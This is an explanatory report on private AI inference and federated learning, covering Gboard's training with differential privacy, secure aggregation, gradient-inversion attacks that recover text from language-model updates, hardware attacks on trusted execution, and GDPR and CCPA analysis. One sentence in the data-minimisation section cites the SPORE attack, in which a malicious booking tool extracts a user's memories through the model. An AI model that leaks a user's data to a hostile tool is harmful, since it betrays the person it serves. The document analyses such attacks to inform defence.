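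*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes breaches of live systems in November 2026 at two smaller providers, Phala and NEAR AI. Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers exploited a flaw in software inside the protected area. Neither incident involved Apple or Google, but both show the limits of attestation, which lets a phone check what software a server runs, not whether that software is sound.

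### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its hardware protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and the researchers used those repetitions to recover secret keys. The attack worked against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used technologies for isolating a program from the rest of a server. It recovered attestation-signing keys from Intel machines, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

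| System | Does TEE.fail apply? |
|---|---|
| Apple's own servers | Not directly, since they don't use Intel's or AMD's technology and their memory is in the same package as the processor |
| Apple's system on Google Cloud | In principle, because it uses Intel TDX |
| Google's ordinary processors | In principle, because they use AMD SEV-SNP |
| Google's AI chips | The researchers did not test them |

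Newer processors don't remove the problem. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential AI chip works alongside fifth-generation AMD processors. The TEE.fail attack also targeted that generation.

An attacker would still have to get into a guarded data centre. Apple has taken two further steps that should make a stolen signing key less useful. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in its system, so a computer elsewhere shouldn't pass as one of them. For components that could leak user data, it also requires proof from security hardware made by at least two independent manufacturers. Neither step would obviously stop somebody from tapping the memory of a machine already in the ledger.

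### Enforced properties and promises

| Protection | What enforces it | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved software reads the request | Attestation and encryption | The chips, and the phone software that checks them |
| Staff can't browse requests | No tools for doing so | That the published software has no serious flaw |
| Nobody can single out Ana's request | Relays and anonymous credentials | That relay operators don't collude with Apple or Google |
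| The server keeps nothing | Software that deletes requests, and disk keys that don't survive a restart | That no hidden channel copies the data first |
| Nobody tampers with the machines | Locks, guards and inventories | The data centre's operator |

The first row lists the strongest protection, because a phone can refuse to send the request. But the same company writes the software for both the server and the phone, and a phone update could weaken the phone's check. The protection in the last row depends mostly on people running a building as promised.

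Google's planned memory would make a breach more harmful. When a server keeps nothing, an intruder sees only the requests the server handles during the intrusion. With lasting memory, the intruder might also read whatever the server decrypts from each connected user's store, perhaps going back years. The keys on users' devices would still protect anyone who didn't connect during the intrusion.

### A few seconds of processing under the GDPR

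The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including collection, consultation and use, "whether or not by automated means". It sets no minimum duration. A server that handles Ana's sentence about the hospital for two seconds has therefore processed health data, even if no person could have read it. The telecom company needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to send the sentence, just as it would to store it.

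The operator of the protected servers would probably be the company's processor, even if it objected that it has no access to the text. Its machines decrypt the text and use it on the company's behalf, and the GDPR's definition of a processor doesn't require anyone to read it. The company and the operator would need a processing contract, and the GDPR's rules on international transfers would also apply if the servers were outside the EU. If Ana asked Siri a private question instead, the household exemption would cover her but not Apple.

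The design helps most with retention. The server keeps no transcript, embedding or log of the prompt after it answers, so it holds nothing for Ana to ask the company to erase and no old chats to preserve under an order like the one against OpenAI. The design also gives the company good evidence that its security is appropriate under Article 32, although the company would have to keep track of newly discovered flaws.

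It does much less for data minimisation, because the server receives whatever the phone puts in the prompt. The telecom company has to limit the prompt's contents on the phone, for example by sending only the note "deferral allowed until September". The app should also limit what the model can pass to outside tools. The phone's check of the server's software would not stop a malicious booking tool from extracting Ana's memories through the model, as in the SPORE attack, because the server would still be running the approved software.

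Keeping Ana's memory in the cloud would bring back the duties that the company avoids when the server deletes her data after each request. Storing data counts as processing even when the data are encrypted, so the company would need a retention period for her cloud store and a way to erase it, such as destroying the keys on her devices. If she lost those devices, someone would still have to notice that the store was no longer in use and delete it.

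## Federated learning in Google's phone keyboard

If the telecom company keeps each customer's conversations on that customer's phone, its agent can't easily learn from all of them together. The company might want it to learn, for example, the many ways people ask for more time to pay. Federated learning can train one shared model on data from many phones without pooling the conversations in an ordinary database. One of the best-documented examples is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which has used the method since a proof of concept in 2017.

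Gboard's language models suggest the next word and rank the words a user may have meant to type. They learn from real typing because people write differently in messages than on web pages. The models have about ten million parameters at most, while those behind support agents commonly have billions. Gboard is therefore evidence about federated learning as a training method but doesn't show how a complete agent would perform.

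### One round of training

In the design that Google used for years, the phones did most of the computing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how it worked. Google first trained a model on public web pages, then improved it in rounds:

1. A phone became eligible when it was charging, idle and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi, provided that enough time had passed since it last took part.
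2. The server chose a group of eligible phones, typically at least 6,500, and sent them the current model.
3. Each phone trained its copy on text stored there. The difference between the new numbers and the old ones was its model update.
4. The phone shrank the update if it exceeded a set size, and sent it to the server.
5. The server added up the updates, mixed in random noise and used the average to change the shared model.
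6. The next round started from the changed model.

After hundreds or thousands of rounds, Google gave the new model to some users in a live test and compared their typing with that of users who still had the old model. It released the new model if typing improved or got no worse.

### How the server averages the updates

The basic method, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It gives each phone a weight in proportion to its data:

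w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here w(t) stands for the model's numbers at the start of round *t*, Δ_k is the update from phone *k*, n_k is the number of records on that phone and n is the total for all phones in the round. Suppose that three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and that their updates to one of the model's numbers are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The weighted average is

(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × −0.1) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.23

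If the number was 1.50 before the round, it is now 1.73. Most of the change comes from the phone with 600 records. If that phone were Ana's, and it held so many records because a long illness had made her write to the company often, her conversations would shape the model more than anyone else's. Gboard's privacy-protected training instead gives every phone the same weight, so these three updates would average about 0.17.

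### Masks that hide each phone's update

An update can reveal what somebody typed even though it contains no sentences. A language model often has some numbers that belong to a single word, such as "hospital", and change only if the training text contains that word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that a server that inspected such an update could list the words the person had recently typed.

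The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing any single update. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

In the example above, each phone first multiplies its update by its number of records. Phones A and B share the mask 70, A and C share 15, and B and C share 200.

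| Phone | Update × records | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +70 +15 | 105 |
| B | −30 | −70 +200 | 100 |
| C | 240 | −15 −200 | 25 |
| Sum | 230 | 0 | 230 |

The phones can add up their record counts in the same way. The server then divides 230 by 1,000 and gets 0.23, as before, but it can't infer anything useful about phone A's original value of 20 from the masked value of 105. Real masks are random numbers from the whole permitted range, and the sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so each masked update looks random.

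Phones often lose their connection halfway through, which leaves uncancelled masks in the sum. Each phone therefore splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and distributes them to the other phones. If phone C disappears and enough phones remain, they can help the server reconstruct C's masks and remove them. But if C was only slow and its update arrived after the server had reconstructed its masks, the server could read the update. To prevent this, each phone also adds a random mask of its own. The other phones will help the server remove either C's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

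All this takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of phones. Two thousand phones make almost two million pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each phone shares masks with only a limited number of others.

The server still receives the sum, which can reveal that at least one phone in the group used the word "hospital", but not which one. The protection also depends on the server following the protocol while the phones exchange keys, because it relays their messages and could impersonate some of them. And secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from memorising an unusual sentence. If Ana's sentence about the hospital influenced the sum strongly enough, somebody might later extract it from the model.

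### A limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy deals with what the finished model might reveal. Let D be the data from all phones, and let D′ be the same data with everything from Ana's phone removed. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results and every such pair of datasets,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. This means that including Ana's data in training can make any result only slightly more or less likely. Epsilon (ε) limits the change in likelihood, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for results that exceed this limit.

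Gboard meets this condition by clipping and noise. An update is a list of millions of numbers, and its overall size ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Clipping limits that size to a maximum C:

Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Xu and colleagues found that a limit of 5 worked well for a British English model. If Ana's update has a size of 20, her phone multiplies every number in it by 5/20, or 0.25. Her phone can then change the sum by no more than 5, however unusual her text is.

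The server then adds random noise to each number in the sum. In the simplest version, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit times a "noise multiplier". Gboard often used a multiplier of 7, which with a clipping limit of 5 gives a standard deviation of 35. The noise is therefore typically several times larger than anything Ana's phone can contribute. When the server divides by 6,500 phones, the noise shrinks to about 0.005, while a change shared by thousands of phones remains. This is why the group needs to be large. Xu and colleagues found that 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7 produced models at least about as good as 500 phones with a multiplier of 0.54.

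Gboard's algorithms improve on this simple version by correlating the noise between rounds. Noise added in a later round partly cancels noise the server added earlier, so the model loses less accuracy for the same privacy guarantee. The algorithms also depend on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, which is why step 1 includes a waiting period, in some cases six days long.

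### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana's phone took part in the training. Before seeing the model, the attacker believes with probability p that it did. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* uses Bayes' rule to show what the model can add. The attacker's new odds are the old odds times a ratio, and differential privacy with δ = 0 limits that ratio to e^ε. The highest confidence the attacker can reach is therefore

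(p × e^ε) / (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

| ε | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted says of larger epsilon values that "this gets scary quite fast". An attacker who starts at even odds remains quite unsure at epsilon 1, but the formula permits near certainty at epsilon 8.

These limits allow for an attacker who may already know everybody else's data, and real attackers usually know far less. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, call an epsilon of 10 "reasonable" for machine learning and an epsilon of 1 "strong". They cite research on simulated attacks which suggests that models may be more private than the worst case implies. That is a fair argument for using the method even when epsilon is large, but the protection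 then rests partly on empirical evidence. A company that published an epsilon of 8 could say that it had limited each phone's influence, but the formula alone would not justify claiming that nobody could tell whether Ana had taken part.

### Protecting one conversation or all of them

A guarantee also depends on whether D′ leaves out one record or everything from one person, because it protects whatever is left out. Both versions may have the same epsilon, so a company can make weak protection look strong by choosing to leave out only one record.

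If the telecom company protects each conversation with an epsilon of 1 and Ana has had eight conversations about her illness, the limit for all eight together is e^8. The attacker's maximum confidence rises from 73% to 99.97%. Customers who contact the company most, often because they are ill or in debt, would get the least protection. In its guidelines, the US standards institute NIST recommends protecting all of a person's data as the safest default, according to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*.

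Gboard's privacy guarantee covers all the data on one device that might be used in training, however much the owner has typed. If Ana used Gboard on a phone and a tablet and both took part, her overall guarantee would be weaker. If she shared the phone with Luis, one guarantee would cover them both together. The telecom company could improve on this, because its customers sign in and it can count all of a customer's devices as one.

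Repeated training also weakens the protection. The guarantees that Xu and colleagues published cover one training run and exclude the privacy loss from tuning the settings or choosing the final version. If the telecom company trained four models on Ana's conversations in a year, each with an epsilon of 2, the simplest calculation, adding them up, would give a total of 8.

### The guarantees Google has published

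Google began clipping updates and adding noise in 2020, but it had no formal privacy guarantee to publish. In 2022 it announced a guarantee for a Spanish-language model, with an epsilon of 8.9. By February 2024, according to Xu and Zhang, more than 30 models had guarantees, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69.

The table gives examples from Xu and colleagues, from *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024), and from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Delta is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, in every row. The populations are Google's estimates of how many phones were available for training.

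| Model | Epsilon | Phones | Effect on typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, ranking of words (2023) | 9.01 | 3.24 million available | 1.0% fewer words changed, typing 0.6% faster |
| Portuguese in Portugal, next word (2023) | 13.69 | 0.83 million available | Users picked suggestions 4.0% more often |
| US English, next word, with secure aggregation (2023) | 4.49 | About 6,500 a round | Users picked suggestions 0.3% less often than with a model without differential privacy |
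| Spanish in Spain (2024) | 3.46 | 4.21 million available | 0.4% fewer words changed, typing 0.1% faster |
| Portuguese in Brazil (2024) | 0.98 | 16.6 million available, about 12,000 a round | 0.1% more words changed, typing 0.2% faster |
| English, protected servers (2026) | About 4 | 3.5 million in each group of the live test | No clear change |

The last epsilon is an estimate, because Daly and colleagues report the guarantee in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a related measure that suits this kind of noise. Its parameter is ρ (rho), and a smaller ρ again means stronger privacy. The new English model has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model it was tested against. In McMahan and colleagues' 2024 figures, a ρ of 0.20 corresponds to an epsilon of 3.93, which suggests an epsilon of about 4 for the new model and between 7 and 8 for the old one.

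The effects on typing are small, and each is measured against what Google used before. The larger gains in the 2023 paper came mostly from replacing an older system that counted word sequences, not from the added privacy. The comparisons do show that clipping and noise need not ruin a small model when millions of phones are available.

This approach is harder with a small population. A telecom company with 100,000 customers that copied Gboard's 6,500 phones a round would have to use each customer's phone about 65 times in 1,000 rounds. In Brazil, Google limited each phone to two rounds out of 2,000. The company could use smaller groups, but the noise would obscure more of what it wanted to learn. It might have to accept a worse model or a much larger epsilon.

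### Synthetic text and protected servers

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) reports that all of Gboard's released language models that learn from user data now use federated learning with differential privacy, and that Google has replaced the older models that used federated learning alone. Two other changes have altered what the phones contribute and where the training happens.

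Google now trains the first model a phone receives partly on synthetic text. The company uses a large language model to select public text on subjects people might discuss by phone, rewrite articles as chats, or invent conversations between relatives. None of this requires access to anyone's messages. Before any training on user data, models trained on this text predicted the next word 22.8% better, in relative terms, than models trained on ordinary web pages. After training on phones, the advantage was slight, and Xu and Zhang still call private training on user data critical for the small models.

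Google has also used small, privately trained models to improve larger ones. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* describes how a small model's scores help identify which invented sentences most resemble real phone typing. Google gives those sentences more weight in the training data for Gboard's proofreading model, so the large model can benefit from patterns in users' typing without training on their text.

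The telecom company could also start with invented conversations about late bills. That would be cheaper than federated training and would not use details of any customer's illness. It would need real conversations only if the invented ones left out something important, such as local expressions.

The other, more radical change moves training off the phone. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted training data, and protected servers do the training. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning, under a definition that Google researchers proposed in 2024. That definition is based on people's control over their data and over the programs that may use them, not on where the computing takes place. But the system departs from the usual promise that raw data never leave the device.

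As with Apple's private cloud, the phone checks the server software against a public log before it sends anything. Here the log must also contain a policy naming the exact programs allowed to use the data. A key service, which also runs on protected servers, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The programs train the model, add the noise and release only the protected results. Outsiders can read the published program and check how it adds the noise.

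| | Older design | Protected servers |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A model update | Encrypted training data |
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about six days of uploads |
| Most rounds in which one phone's data took part, for an English model after 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| Time to train the English model in the live test | Two months | Three weeks |
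| Who can check the server's part | Nobody outside Google | Anyone who can read the published software |

The servers have all the uploads before training starts, so they can spread each phone's data evenly over the rounds. Most of the stronger privacy guarantee comes from this scheduling rather than from any new idea about privacy.

The older design's published guarantees assumed that Google added the noise correctly, which users had to trust because they couldn't check. In 2023, only two of more than 20 models used secure aggregation, which was noticeably slower. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the use of secure aggregation remained limited because phones had to stay online through several exchanges.

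However, a failure of the new system could be worse, because a break-in at a protected server could expose the text itself, whereas one at the older server might have exposed updates. The protected servers use AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, both of which the TEE.fail attack defeated with physical access. Gascón and Raykova also expect researchers to keep finding side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through timing. Their solution is a new form of secure aggregation that needs a single message from each phone and keeps individual data encrypted even inside the protected server. Google announced it for statistics about Android's safety features, not for training Gboard. The method computes sums, whereas the new Gboard system has to decrypt the text to train on it.

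Users also need an accurate explanation. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, an undated help page, says that federated learning "doesn’t send the text you speak or type to Google". This statement fits the older design but is hard to reconcile with uploads of encrypted training data. The page also says that federated learning is on by default and that users can turn it off.

A telecom company in Valencia should not copy that default. Training a model for other customers isn't strictly necessary to settle Ana's bill, so the ePrivacy Directive would generally require her consent. If the company used the newer design, it would also have an encrypted copy of her conversations until the keys expired. The paper gives 30 days as an example of the expiry period, and the key service enforces it only on a "best-effort" basis. If Ana asked for deletion before then, the company would have to find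 and erase her upload too.

### Why the shared model can't remember Ana's evening calls

Federated learning works best when the useful data are on the phones and include the correct answers. Gboard meets both conditions, since the next word a person types shows whether the prediction was correct. The telecom company has a weaker case because its payment records are already on its own servers, where it can study which plans customers keep up. But it lacks the language of conversations that stay on the phones. From these, a small shared model might learn that "I was laid up" often refers to illness, that "can it wait till Friday" is a request for more time, or that "try me after work" states a preference about calls.

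The model would not learn that Ana prefers evenings, because every phone receives the same model and it has no entries for individual customers. If most people prefer morning calls, the average of their updates will make the model predict mornings, and Ana's update can shift it only slightly toward evenings.

Differential privacy can turn this tendency into a firm limit. Suppose a model trained without Ana's phone has a 2% chance of answering "after seven in the evening" when given her customer number. At epsilon 1, with delta zero, including her phone could raise that chance to no more than 2% × e, or about 5.4%, so a model that reliably gave that answer would break the guarantee. At epsilon 8, the formula alone would allow the model to give it reliably, although one clipped update among thousands is very unlikely to cause this.

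Gboard stores personal words separately from the shared model. According to Google's *Fix problems with Gboard*, the words Gboard saves to help with spelling stay on the user's device, where the user can delete them. Deleting them doesn't retrain the shared model. Whether that model or the updates used to train it still count as personal data is a separate legal question.

The telecom app would need the same division between a shared model and each customer's own memory store. The shared model could help each phone recognise a preference about calls, but Ana's phone would still have to save "Ana: evenings" in her store.

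## Whether model updates and trained models are still personal data

Suppose that in May Ana's phone takes part in federated training and sends the telecom company a model update computed partly from her sentence about the hospital. In July the company gives the trained model to all its customers. When she asks for deletion in September, the company may reply that it never received her conversations. That reply is sufficient only if neither the update nor the trained model is personal data about her.

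### The European report on federated learning

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and Spain's AEPD (2025) published a joint report on federated learning in June 2025. They warn against assuming that the updates or the resulting model are anonymous. The report describes the technology and its effects but does not set out EDPS policy.

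Personal data can appear on each device, in what the devices send, and in the finished model. The devices are the easy case, because training on Ana's messages is processing even if it happens on her phone. The company therefore needs a legal basis for the training and must tell her about it.

Like keeping memories on the phone, federated learning leaves the company with no central collection of conversations to reuse or to lose in a break-in. The EDPS and the AEPD also think that it could help a company show that large-scale processing of health data is proportionate. Federated learning minimises transfers, but they note that it doesn't reduce the amount of data each device uses for training. Ana's phone may still learn from every message she has written about her illness.

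The main risk is that an attacker works out private information from an update. The attacker might also infer that a particular person's data were used in training, which is sensitive if the model was built from conversations about unpaid bills. Because nobody can see all the data, the company can't compare one phone's records with another's to find errors, and a participant could feed in false conversations to distort the model.

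The report's remedies can conflict. It suggests checking individual updates for statistical anomalies to catch such tampering, but it also recommends cryptographic methods that hide those updates. A company that wants both needs a further protocol, in which each phone proves that its update is within set limits without revealing it.

The EDPS and the AEPD expect reconstruction of training data to be complicated, to work for only a fraction of the data and to be impossible in most cases. They give no measurements, so their view has to be checked against experiments.

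### Recovering text from an update

An update is built from gradients, which list how far and in which direction each of the model's numbers should move to fit the training text better. Recovering the text from this list is called gradient inversion. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) traces the technique to 2019. Early attacks mainly targeted images, because an attacker can adjust a pixel little by little but can't do the same with a word. By 2024, an attack called DAGER could reconstruct whole batches of text exactly. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and Ma, 2025) describes another attack of that period, which recovered 92.9% of the training text in its best result.

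These attacks work because the server knows the model it sent out. In a layer that multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the gradient for the weights is

∇W = Xᵀ × ∇Y

where Y is the layer's output and ∇Y is the gradient for that output. Each row of X is a list of numbers representing one word of Ana's message, so each column of ∇W is a weighted mixture of her words. An attacker can go through the vocabulary and check which words could have produced those mixtures. "Hospital" will usually pass if Ana wrote it, and most words she didn't write will fail. The test gets weaker as more text goes into one gradient. Once there are about as many words as there are numbers in each word's list, almost any word passes.

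Li and Li designed their attack for that harder situation. It first uses the structure of the gradient to draw up a short list of likely words, then assembles them into candidate sentences. Finally, it computes the gradient g_i that each candidate would have produced and looks for a small set of candidates that together explain the gradient the server received:

g ≈ α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_B g_B

Here B is the number of texts in the batch, and each α is a weight. The attack picks the sentence that explains most of g, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder.

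The attacker in these tests is a server that follows the training protocol but examines what it receives, which is one participant's gradient averaged over the whole batch. Li and Li tested three language models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. Their attack did better than earlier ones, especially on long film reviews, and still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. The reconstructions were often imperfect, but some errors were too small to protect Ana. In one batch of eight, "because it's really, really bad!" came back without the second "really".

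*MineGrad* (2026) extends the risk to LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation because participants adjust only small tables of numbers added to a large model. A telecom company would probably choose it, because phones can't retrain billions of numbers. The attack recovers the average of the words at a given position across the messages in a batch, then looks for the vocabulary words most similar to that average. If one message has "hospital" as its fifth word and another has "payment", their average still resembles both. The researchers recovered text belonging to two users from a combined gradient.

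The evidence on defences is more limited. Li and Li ran an exploratory test with random noise but left full differentially private training, with clipping and a calculated privacy guarantee, for later work. *MineGrad* tested clipping and noise on RoBERTa-base, which is much smaller than the models used in support agents.

These results support the European warning about single updates. Ana's phone probably holds fewer messages to her telecom company than the 128 texts in a batch. The results don't carry over to a clipped and noisy sum of updates from thousands of phones, such as Gboard's, and nobody in these experiments recovered text from such a sum.

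### The EU's legal test

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under its recitals, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". In September 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained whose means count in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). In that case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information that linked them to the people who wrote them.

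The court held that such data are not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte couldn't realistically identify who wrote the comments, they might be anonymous to Deloitte but still personal data for the SRB. But the SRB still had to tell people beforehand that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depends on what the SRB knew when it collected them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

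For AI models, the main text is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator requested after Meta paused its plan to train on public posts. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract the data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities decide case by case, and the company has to document its claim that the model is anonymous.

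The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, set out a more general method. The company first identifies everyone for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous. Then it applies three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect a record to one in another dataset that relates, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person. (Inside Privacy (2026) summarises this criterion.)
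- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

The inference criterion matters most for models. Suppose the telecom company's model has learned that "I was laid up" usually refers to illness. Anyone could use it to guess that Ana was ill when she wrote those words, but the EDPB wouldn't treat that guess as meaningful in this sense because it rests on how people in general speak. To identify inferences that depend on a particular person's data, the EDPB proposes comparing results produced with and without that person's data. If a model trained with Ana's messages completes "Ana missed the March payment because" with "she was in hospital", and an otherwise identical model trained without them doesn't, the conclusion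 came from her data.

### One update, a sum and a released model

A single update is a list of numbers that probably no other phone would produce, so it fails the record isolation criterion. The server can usually tell which phone sent it, and published attacks might recover some of the text. Even if the company adds up the updates immediately and has no wish to read them, the EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. The company should therefore treat Ana's update as personal data, and as health data if her hospital stay influenced it.

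Secure aggregation makes the question harder, because the server receives only a masked update that looks random. Under the draft guidelines, encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access, but it is reversible by design. An outsider who intercepted the masked update could do little with it. The telecom company, however, writes the app that creates the masks and could release a version that discloses them. Published code and independent checks of the app would strengthen the company's claim that it is not reasonably likely to do so.

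Adding updates together doesn't automatically make them anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes its engineers' total pay, €550,000. Someone who knows that five of the six engineers earn €480,000 between them can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In a federation of two companies, each can likewise subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With 6,500 phones, an attacker would need to know nearly all the other updates, and the noise would still hide much of what was left after the subtraction.

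The sum may still reveal that somebody mentioned a hospital, but that alone doesn't necessarily make it personal data. The EDPB gives the example of an attacker who correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell whose it is. It concludes that this attack doesn't breach the inference criterion. The answer would change if the recovered text included Ana's name, or her town and an unusual illness.

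A released model reaches many more people, including criminals and acquaintances who already know something about Ana. The company also can't average the risk over all its customers, because under the draft a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the protection works for every person in it. By that standard, a model that outputs Ana's sentence isn't anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about a million other customers.

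| What somebody holds | How it could lead to Ana | Probable answer under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| One readable update | The server knows the phone and may recover her words | Personal data |
| One masked update | Somebody obtains the masks or changes the app | Perhaps anonymous for an outsider, doubtful for the company |
| The sum of two companies' updates | Each company subtracts its own | Personal data if the other's update reveals a customer |
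| A noisy sum from thousands of phones | An attacker knows almost all the other updates | Often anonymous |
| A released model | Somebody questions it or examines its numbers | Depends on the training method and on tests |

Even where the result is anonymous, the GDPR still applies to the process of producing it. The EDPB requires a legal basis for anonymising personal data, and an Article 9 exception if they include health data. The company would therefore probably need Ana's explicit consent before her phone trained on the sentence about the hospital.

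### The draft and the proposed new definition

The EDPB's consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, so the final wording may differ. The guidelines can't change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the European Commission has tried to do so separately. Its Digital Omnibus package, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025, would have added a paragraph to that definition. Under that paragraph, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify them.

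The second part matters a lot for a released model. Under the EDPB's draft, if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data count as personal for the company too. Under the Commission's wording, a telecom company that couldn't extract Ana's sentence from the model might have argued that the model wasn't personal data in its hands, even though a more skilled attacker could download the model and extract the sentence.

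Supporters could reasonably say that the Commission was writing the SRB judgment into law and sparing organisations from duties towards people they can't identify. The head of the EDPS objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. Under the judgment, whether data is personal depends on the circumstances of each transfer, so the objection seems right about the rule on later recipients.

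IAPP (2026) reported that the member states had removed the new definition in a compromise text of 20 February, and the Council of the EU's October position also leaves it out. White adds that the Council's text includes an amendment on pseudonymisation standards and new safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI. Parliament must agree on its own position before the institutions can negotiate. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting Parliament's position, opposes changing the definition. The Commission's version now has little visible support, and the existing definition still applies.

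### California's standard for deidentified information

The CCPA excludes "deidentified" information, which a business can't reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer information about one. The business must also take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the information with a consumer or household, commit publicly not to reidentify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

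Contracts therefore play different roles in the two laws. Under the CCPA, information is deidentified only if its recipients are under contract. Under the GDPR, the EDPB treats a contractual ban as a supplement to technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore the contract. If the telecom company sent the model to a million phones and banned extraction in the app's terms, it might meet the CCPA's contract requirement, but the ban would add little under the GDPR if extraction were easy.

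Ana's readable update would probably fail the California standard because the company could link it to her phone. A sum of updates from thousands of phones may fall under the separate exclusion for aggregate consumer information, which covers information about a group that nobody can reasonably link to any consumer or household.

The finished model may fall under the CCPA's rule that personal information can exist in an AI system that is able to output it. Like the EDPB's question about queries, the rule focuses on what a system can produce, so it is somewhat unclear how it applies to a model with a filter. If the model runs on the company's servers behind a filter that reliably blocks Ana's sentence, the company could argue that the system as a whole can't output it. That argument is much weaker for a model on customers' phones, where somebody could remove the filter.

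### What deletion requires after training

If the model is anonymous, Ana's right to erasure doesn't apply to it, although the company must still delete any update or training record that remains personal data. If the model contains personal data about her, Article 17 applies to the model as it would to a database, and the difficulty of removing the data isn't one of the listed exceptions.

California gives the company more choice, because it can answer a deletion request by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the information. The company might therefore only need to change the model so that it can no longer reveal anything about Ana, even if her messages have left some trace in its weights.

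Regulators can impose stronger measures when the training was unlawful. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' photos. In the EU, Article 58 lets authorities order the erasure of personal data, and the EDPB's opinion lets them choose measures that are necessary and proportionate. But if a company trains a model unlawfully and then shows that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation. The company might then profit from the unlawful training, although it would first have to prove anonymity to a demanding standard, and the authority could still punish the training.

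**Retraining** is the clearest remedy. The company starts from a model that has never been trained on Ana's data and repeats the process without her phone. Training the July model further wouldn't remove her influence, because it would start from numbers her messages had already affected. In a federation, the company can't repeat the old training exactly, since phones have been replaced and their owners have deleted messages, so it would be making a new model. Google took two months to train one English keyboard model on phones, so retraining after every request is unrealistic. Retraining from a clean starting point every few months is more practical, but Ana would have to wait, and the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay.

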